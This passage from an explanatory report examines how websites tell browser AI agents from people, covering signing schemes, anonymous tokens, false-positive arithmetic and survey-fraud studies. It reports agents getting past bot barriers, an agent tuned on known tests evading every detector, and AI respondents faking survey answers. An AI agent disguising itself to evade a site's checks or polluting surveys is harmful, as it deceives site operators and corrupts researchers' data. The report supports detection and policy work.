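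Cloudflare acknowledges that some operators identify themselves to get predictable access, while others don't because they expect sites to block them, want anonymity or act for individual users. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-identification is too unreliable to be a site's only defence, since malicious operators can skip it and even well-meaning ones may use it inconsistently.

Slides about reCAPTCHA from an IETF meeting are more optimistic and describe everyone's incentives as aligned: users want to automate tasks, agents are meant to be useful, and sites want customers even if they come through an agent. On this view, the obstacle is that anti-abuse systems associate automation with abuse. Aligned incentives are plausible for a hotel with empty rooms, but less so for Amazon, which competes with the agents it refuses, or for a newspaper that depends on people seeing its advertisements.

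There is little evidence on whether signed agents get better access. No published experiment appears to have compared the same agent with and without its signature. In the French test, ChatGPT Agent got into fewer of the protected sites than OpenClaw, a local agent, and it failed Cloudflare's Turnstile even though Cloudflare is one of the main companies that verify signatures. These results show no sign of an advantage from signing, but they don't isolate its effect because the two agents differed in many other ways.

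Browserbase, a cloud-browser company, works with Cloudflare on signing. It compares a signature to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. According to Agent Community, Cloudflare's customers can choose to allow signed traffic or challenge it. Signing therefore makes it easier for sites to either admit an agent or turn it away.

Signing can help an agent gain access to sites, and it also helps sites tell the agent from impostors. If attackers use an agent's name to try stolen passwords, sites may block all requests under that name, including those from the real agent's users. Signing would also help a company meet a demand to disclose its agent, like the one Amazon made of Perplexity.

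### Proving an earlier check without revealing an identity

Signing suits companies that are willing to be recognised. Someone reading the news, with or without an assistant, may not want each site to know who they are. Privacy Pass, another IETF standard, is meant for such visitors. After a visitor passes a check, such as a CAPTCHA, an issuer gives the visitor's software a supply of tokens. The software can later give a token to a site that trusts the issuer, and the site may skip its own check. Cloudflare has accepted these tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mainly from services that hide their users' IP addresses.

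The site must not be able to connect the token with the earlier check, even if it shares records with the issuer. One way to achieve this is for the issuer to sign the token without seeing it. In a simplified version of this method, called blind RSA, the issuer has a public number *e* and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number (the arithmetic is modular, like that of a clock). The visitor's software picks a random token *m* and a second random number *r*. It sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ, and the issuer returns

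(*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*.

The software then divides by *r*, which leaves *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token. The issuer saw only the product of *m* and *r*ᵉ. Since *r* could have been almost anything, the issuer can't recognise the token when a site later receives it.

Cloudflare concedes that the tokens have several limits. If a visitor gets 100 tokens and misbehaves after using one or two, nobody can cancel the rest. Each token works only once, so the software has to keep fetching more. Sites also have no way to report whether an issuer's tokens tend to come from good visitors, which makes it hard for a new issuer to earn trust. A visitor's IP address, cookies or timing may still link its visits, even though the tokens don't. Cloudflare is helping to develop replacements, including Anonymous Credit Tokens, which could let a visitor prove a good history with a service without revealing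 which user it is.

Agents also make CAPTCHA-based tokens less useful, because a token for solving a CAPTCHA proves only that something solved it, and the best models now solve many types. A token could instead show that the agent's operator has been checked. In July 2026 Rescorla, one of the engineers who had questioned the signing proposal, and Richard Barnes of Cisco described a design of this kind in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). They call it an early draft that has not yet had much security analysis.

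In their design, an organisation called an anchor vets the bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues an endorsement. When the bot first visits a site, it shows that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor by using a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The site, or a service working for it, then issues a credential that allows a limited number of requests. The proof includes a code that stays the same for that endorsement, site and period, so the site can recognise and refuse a second application if the bot uses up its requests and tries to get a new credential.

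The site learns which anchor vouched for the bot, but not which bot it is. It can limit each bot's requests or admit only bots that meet some condition, but it can't block one particular bot or review its past behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes chose this so that sites couldn't single out individual bots, but they acknowledge that it makes abuse such as credential stuffing harder to detect. The marketplace in Cequence's report would have known that some customer of a certain anchor was trying stolen passwords, but would have had to identify which one by other means.

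### Decentralised, anonymous and accountable

Cloudflare argues that a system for governing access cannot be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once. Accountable here roughly means that misbehaviour has consequences for whoever is responsible. The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked client can return with a new account. Logging in through an existing account makes visitors accountable but reveals who they are. Cloudflare thinks that combining anonymity with accountability would probably require central rules and enforcement, and reports that no widely used system offers both to the same party.

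The company gives examples but no proof, and the two drafts suggest that the properties are matters of degree. Web Bot Auth ought to be decentralised and accountable, since anyone can publish a key and the operator gives up anonymity. But an operator whose address is blocked can abandon it and buy a new domain name. Being blocked hurts an operator only if sites trust established names more than new ones, and that puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

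Anonymous Bot Authentication, by contrast, offers all three to some degree. Several independent anchors can exist, the bot stays anonymous, and the site can still enforce a limit, but the limit weakens as the number of anchors grows. If a site allows 100 requests a day per credential and accepts 20 anchors, an operator that registers with all of them can make 2,000 requests a day, and the site can't tell that they come from the same operator. Accepting fewer anchors would tighten the limit but give each anchor more power over who can use the site.

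Cloudflare's claim therefore seems right for the strong forms of the three properties. If nobody can link an operator's credentials to each other and nobody limits how many it can get, losing one hardly affects it. The claim is too strict for practical choices, because many sites mainly want to limit the load on their servers and can do that without knowing who is visiting. Cloudflare doesn't seem to regard it as a strict law either, since the same post ends by hoping for a web that is private, open and accountable.

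### Who could be shut out

Cloudflare acknowledges that under its own proposal, once sites can ask for anonymous proofs, they can ask for proof of almost anything. A token that now shows someone solved a CAPTCHA could later show that they have a device approved by its manufacturer, or an account with Apple or Google. People with older devices or less common software would lose access to sites that required such proof.

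The company replies that such barriers already exist, since sites increasingly require accounts and block shared connections. Without anonymous proofs, it argues, sites would have to rely even more on fingerprinting. A browser could show the user what a site is asking for and help them refuse, which it can't easily do when the site reads a fingerprint in the background. Cloudflare would test any new system by whether people anywhere can build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. It writes that "we should stop" if approval from particular manufacturers became the only workable signal.

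The comparison with fingerprinting is persuasive, because people with unusual devices already risk looking suspicious to a detector. The proposed test is less reassuring, because Cloudflare can apply it to its own products but each site decides which proofs to require. The technology would let a bank accept only two brands of phone, for example.

Signatures raise a similar concern about small agents. Anyone can publish a key, but a signature helps only if sites trust the signer, and many site owners will leave that judgement to the company that filters their traffic. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a recognised "signed agent" must act mainly for end users, sign through its platform and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community objects that the programme is centralised. Operators have to apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, so a new agent could sign every request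 correctly and still not qualify. Cloudflare also removes operators from the list if their traffic goes quiet.

Cloudflare responds that no single gatekeeper should control who takes part, and that sites should choose which issuers to trust. It has also published a format for lists of signing agents, which in principle lets others maintain their own. But Cloudflare filters traffic for so many websites that its default settings may affect small agents more than the standard's openness does. Anonymous credentials wouldn't necessarily spread this power. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large network could run its own anchor, but that bots wouldn't bother to register with a small site.

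The next round of standards work could change this balance. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but hasn't named its members, so it isn't yet clear whether the makers of small agents have any say in it.

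## Why the contest may come to favour agents, and the case against

Signatures and anonymous tokens only help with visitors that choose to use them, so websites still need detection for everyone else. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race like the one over earlier bots. Agents have two lasting advantages. An agent that runs on its user's own computer has little to fake, and a site that blocks a visitor by mistake may lose a customer. But sites control the page and can change their tests without warning. If detection fails, they can demand an account or a payment, although that would also shut out people who now read the web without logging in.

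### Genuine signals and the search for contradictions

Many techniques for catching disguised bots look for something false, so they are of little use against an agent that runs in its user's own browser and falsifies nothing.

The usual reply is that an agent has to look right at every layer, from the connection to the click, while a site needs to find only one contradiction. Fayolle and colleagues think it is currently difficult to fake a fingerprint convincingly across all layers, and the stealth modes they tested often made agents easier to detect. Probability also seems to favour the site, since an agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

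But people have to pass the same checks. If each one wrongly flagged 0.5% of human visitors, ten independent checks would together flag 4.9% of them. People's signals also contradict each other, for example when an employer routes its staff's traffic through a proxy in another country. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a set of detection tests to 211 people who took a survey in person. The best single test flagged none of them, but 2.4% failed at least one of the best five. A site can reduce such errors by adding up weak evidence instead of acting on any one contradiction, but then a single contradiction is no longer enough to catch an agent.

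The reply also works better against agents that alter their browser than against one like Claude for Chrome. To catch Claude, a site would have to look for a mismatch between an ordinary browser and unusual behaviour, such as text appearing in a field without key presses. A password manager can produce the same mismatch.

### Signs that an update could remove

The automation interface's traces are side effects of how a product delivers clicks and text, so a developer could remove a trace in an update without trying to hide the agent. The most convincing agent in Nilforushan and colleagues' benchmark had already passed every check.

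An update can also create a new sign that a visitor is an agent. During the Davis test, ChatGPT Agent's browser sometimes identified its system as a Mac, but the agent still pasted text with the Windows and Linux shortcut. In the tests on recognising models, retraining the detectors on examples of the changed behaviour restored most of their lost accuracy. A site can only retrain its detector this way if it knows which visits came from the changed agent, which is easy with a product anyone can buy but hard with one that a criminal group keeps to itself.

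Imitating a person also makes an agent slower. At the students' average speed of 4.6 keys a second, a 1,000-character reply takes more than three and a half minutes to type, compared with less than one minute at Manus's speed. A company that sells convenience has little reason to accept the delay while most sites admit its agent, but someone running many fraudulent accounts might not mind waiting. Behavioural detection could therefore keep working against ordinary commercial agents for some time after it stops working against the operators that sites most want to keep out.

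### Tests that the visitor hasn't seen

A site can change its tests without telling anyone, and it can watch a visitor for the whole session, as Cloudflare's Precursor does. Lee and Elmore hope this will make imitation no longer worthwhile.

The survey trial by Zhang and colleagues is the best evidence that keeping tests secret matters. Independent experts who had not seen the survey built six agents to get through it, and the tests caught all six every time. Another agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. The researchers conclude that people who run surveys should vary their tests and keep developing new ones.

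Most websites would find this advice hard to follow because they rely on a detection company that gives thousands of customers much the same product. An operator who learns how to get past it on one site may be able to get past it on all the others. Changing a test also gains little time if the other side responds quickly. Amazon says Perplexity got around its barrier within a day.

### What a false alarm costs

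If a site receives a million visits, 2% of them from agents, a detector that catches 99% of agents will flag 19,800 of the 20,000 agent visits. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how many of the 980,000 human visits it also flags.

| False positive rate | Human visits flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 27,440 | 42% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 95% |
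| 0.01% | 98 | 99.5% |

The general formula is

precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*),

where *s* is the share of visits made by agents, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. A rate of 1% sounds low, but on this site it would make one flag in three wrong, because people make 49 times as many visits as agents.

The best classifier in the Davis test made no mistakes, but the test was too small to show which row of the table would apply. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their 546 human sessions, or about 109. Dividing three by 109, as in the earlier calculation for the French study, gives an upper limit of 2.8% for the error rate. A detector with the error rate in the worst row could therefore also have made no mistakes.

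Even that limit is too low, because it treats the 109 sessions as independent, although each student contributed about ten sessions to the full dataset. A random fifth of the sessions would include roughly 50 students, and counting each student only once would raise the limit to about 6%. The training data probably included other sessions from many of the same students, which would have made the test easier.

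Researchers would need about 3,000 independent human visits, none of them wrongly flagged as a bot, to show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below the 0.01% DataDome advertises. None of the laboratory tests of browser agents had anywhere near that many people doing ordinary web tasks.

Better imitation would make a detector's flags less reliable, even if the detector wrongly flagged no more people than before. If the detector in the example caught only half of the agents and still flagged 1% of people, about half of its flags would be wrong. Growth in agent traffic would have the opposite effect. If agents made 20% of the visits, 96% of the original detector's flags would be correct, even if it still flagged 1% of people. But many of those agents would be working for customers, so the site would have less reason to block them.

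A site can run a further check on the visitors it flags instead of blocking them all. If it gave the 9,800 people in the second row a CAPTCHA and they did as well as the annotators in *CaptchaArena*, who solved 94.1%, about 580 would fail. But the better models in that benchmark solved between half and two thirds of the puzzles, so many agents would get in too. Fear of losing customers is less of a reason to let suspected agents through at a checkout, where a shop can ask the customer to confirm the order, than on a news page, where there is nothing to confirm.

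### Cheaper models

Fayolle and colleagues expect the running costs that now limit large-scale use of agents to become less of an obstacle. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tasks. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.23-fold fall on another. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity.

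These figures don't translate directly into the cost of a website visit, because the operator also pays for the browser and perhaps for a clean internet connection. A lower price lets an operator make more attempts but doesn't make each attempt look more human.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of completing the same online survey with nine agent configurations, running each 40 times. Manus cost $1.81 per survey, Comet and ChatGPT Agent about $0.50 each, and the cheapest configuration with a commercial model $0.04. Three others ran freely available models on the researchers' own computer, so beyond hardware and setup time, they cost only electricity. Human participants had received £0.75, or about a dollar. Running costs alone would therefore not deter someone who wanted the payment.

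Subscription limits may be a bigger obstacle for commercial agents. The $20 monthly plans for Comet and ChatGPT Agent covered only 40 tasks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) argues that such limits make agents less profitable for survey participants than using a language model directly. In its tests in February 2026, Perplexity's agent completed a survey in only seven of 30 attempts, and each time it selected the answer saying it couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use AI.

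### Surveys, where sites have few signals

Detection is difficult in online surveys because the visit is short, the visitor is a stranger, and the payment gives people a reason to cheat. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading carefully. A language model processes every word, so these checks were unlikely to stop it. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted result in seven national polls before the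 2024 US election. That is at most $2.60 per poll, although so few responses could matter only because the polls were nearly tied.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a platform. Companies that recruit participants, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, keep a history of each account, check devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. Westwood didn't test an agent under those conditions and withheld the code, so others couldn't reproduce the results. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The distinction is still a good one and applies to other websites too, since a shop that knows a customer's order history has far more evidence than a survey page has about a stranger.

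Zhang and colleagues later ran the same survey on agents, people and seven survey platforms. They started with 12 detection tests and kept the five that caught many agents and very few people.

| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Participants from Prolific | 6.0% |
| Participants from CloudResearch's MTurk service | 41.0% |
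| Commercial agents working alone | 100% |
| Atlas with human help | 66.7% |
| Six agents built without knowledge of the tests | 100% |
| One agent built with knowledge of the tests | 0% (of four tests) |

The most effective test measured typing. By itself, it flagged every commercial agent that worked alone and none of the 211 people, which supports the Davis result with a different group of people. Another effective test asked for knowledge that few people have, so a correct answer was suspicious. Both rely on differences between how an AI and a person work rather than on things an AI can't do, so such tests may last longer than CAPTCHAs, which stop working once models can solve them.

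The 2.4% represents only five people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The 2.4% figure is also probably somewhat low, since the researchers chose the tests partly because these same people passed them.

The platform results show that the same detector can be reliable on one platform but not another. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people on every platform, about 96% of the flags on MTurk would be right, but only about 60% of those on Prolific. Both figures could be too high, since people at home may paste text or look up answers in ways that people in a supervised session wouldn't.

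The agent that nobody caught took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent would be too slow and expensive to make money, but that may soon change. If its cost fell 13-fold in a year, as benchmark costs did in Epoch AI's estimate, running it would cost about $0.48. Someone who wanted to change a poll's result might also be willing to lose money on each response.

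Undetected agents may already affect results. Participants in the trial also rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The MTurk group averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. People who had used AI to write their answers would presumably also have given high ratings, so agents may not explain the whole effect.

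Another study found far fewer agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, so the researchers think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

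Prolific's detector had made no errors on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. By itself, the human sample is compatible with a false positive rate of 2.4%. The later results suggest a lower rate, because the detector flagged fewer than 1% of responses. If nearly all the participants were human, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of people. But the low number of flags doesn't show how many agents the detector missed. Westwood, who declined to join the study, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the detector.

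Rilla and colleagues found no single check that caught all nine of their configurations, although each configuration failed at least one. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 flagged Manus in every run but never flagged Comet, which was detectable because it pasted text. The agents' text distinguished them from people better than their response times or ratings did. The free models produced the least human text, but their response times were closer to people's than the commercial agents' were. The response-time result doesn't conflict with the strong results for typing, because Rilla and colleagues didn't analyse the rhythm of individual key presses. They also didn't train any model to write like the participants. Such training might have made the text less useful for detection.

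Few websites other than surveys could use the text in this way, because few collect opinions in the visitor's own words. A shop, for example, mostly collects an address and a card number.

### Privacy limits on what sites collect

Sites could detect bots better by collecting more data about each visitor, but Cloudflare points out that the same data can be used to track people for advertising. Browser features and laws that restrict tracking may therefore restrict detection too. This favours agents, because a site that can't keep a long record of how each customer types has less to compare with a new visit.

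Collecting less data doesn't always weaken protection, though. Fayolle and colleagues describe Prosopo's CAPTCHA as a privacy-friendly alternative to Google's reCAPTCHA, which examines data such as cookies, device history and browsing behaviour. Prosopo's CAPTCHA also stopped more agents in their test, largely because the agents were bad at operating the puzzle. As agents get better at these puzzles, sites will have more reason to collect the personal data that the puzzles let them do without.

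### Accounts, payment and the open web

A site that can't recognise agents can still make every visitor log in, pay or prove something before entering. Fayolle and colleagues expect future defences to rely more on signatures and on proofs from a visitor's hardware. These measures would work even if sites couldn't tell an agent's behaviour from a person's, so they are the strongest reason to doubt that better imitation will give agents unrestricted access to the web.

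An account doesn't prove that a person is present. Comet's agent, for example, shopped on Amazon through its users' own accounts. But a site can limit or close an account, and a long history of normal purchases takes time to build. Rothschild and colleagues say this is what protects the better survey platforms.

Charging per page discourages bulk copying more than individual use. If a site charged one cent a page, someone who read 50 pages, with or without an agent, would pay 50 cents, while a crawler that copied a million pages would cost its operator $10,000. Charging only bots is harder. Wang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" scheme, which lets sites bill AI bots, still requires the site to detect them.

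Cloudflare predicts that if current defences become less effective, many sites will require an account to see any content. Readers would lose free articles that need no login, including offers such as "three free articles a month". Some publishers might leave the web and sell their material directly to AI companies or publish it only on large platforms. People would then depend on a few companies for much of their information, and publishers would have fewer ways to reach readers.

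Cloudflare sells bot protection and is helping to develop the anonymous credentials it recommends instead, so it has an interest in this prediction. It gives no figures for how many sites have made the change. But any publisher that depends on advertising does have the incentive Cloudflare describes, because an agent can read an article without its user seeing the ads.

A login requirement would also affect people who don't use an agent. Someone who follows a link from a search engine would have to create an account to read one page, and the site could keep a record of everything they read. If they logged in with an account from a large company to save time, that company could learn which sites they visit. Shops and banks would lose little, since their customers already log in to buy something or see a balance. Sites that people now visit without an account, such as newspapers, forums and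 reference works, would lose the most, along with their readers.
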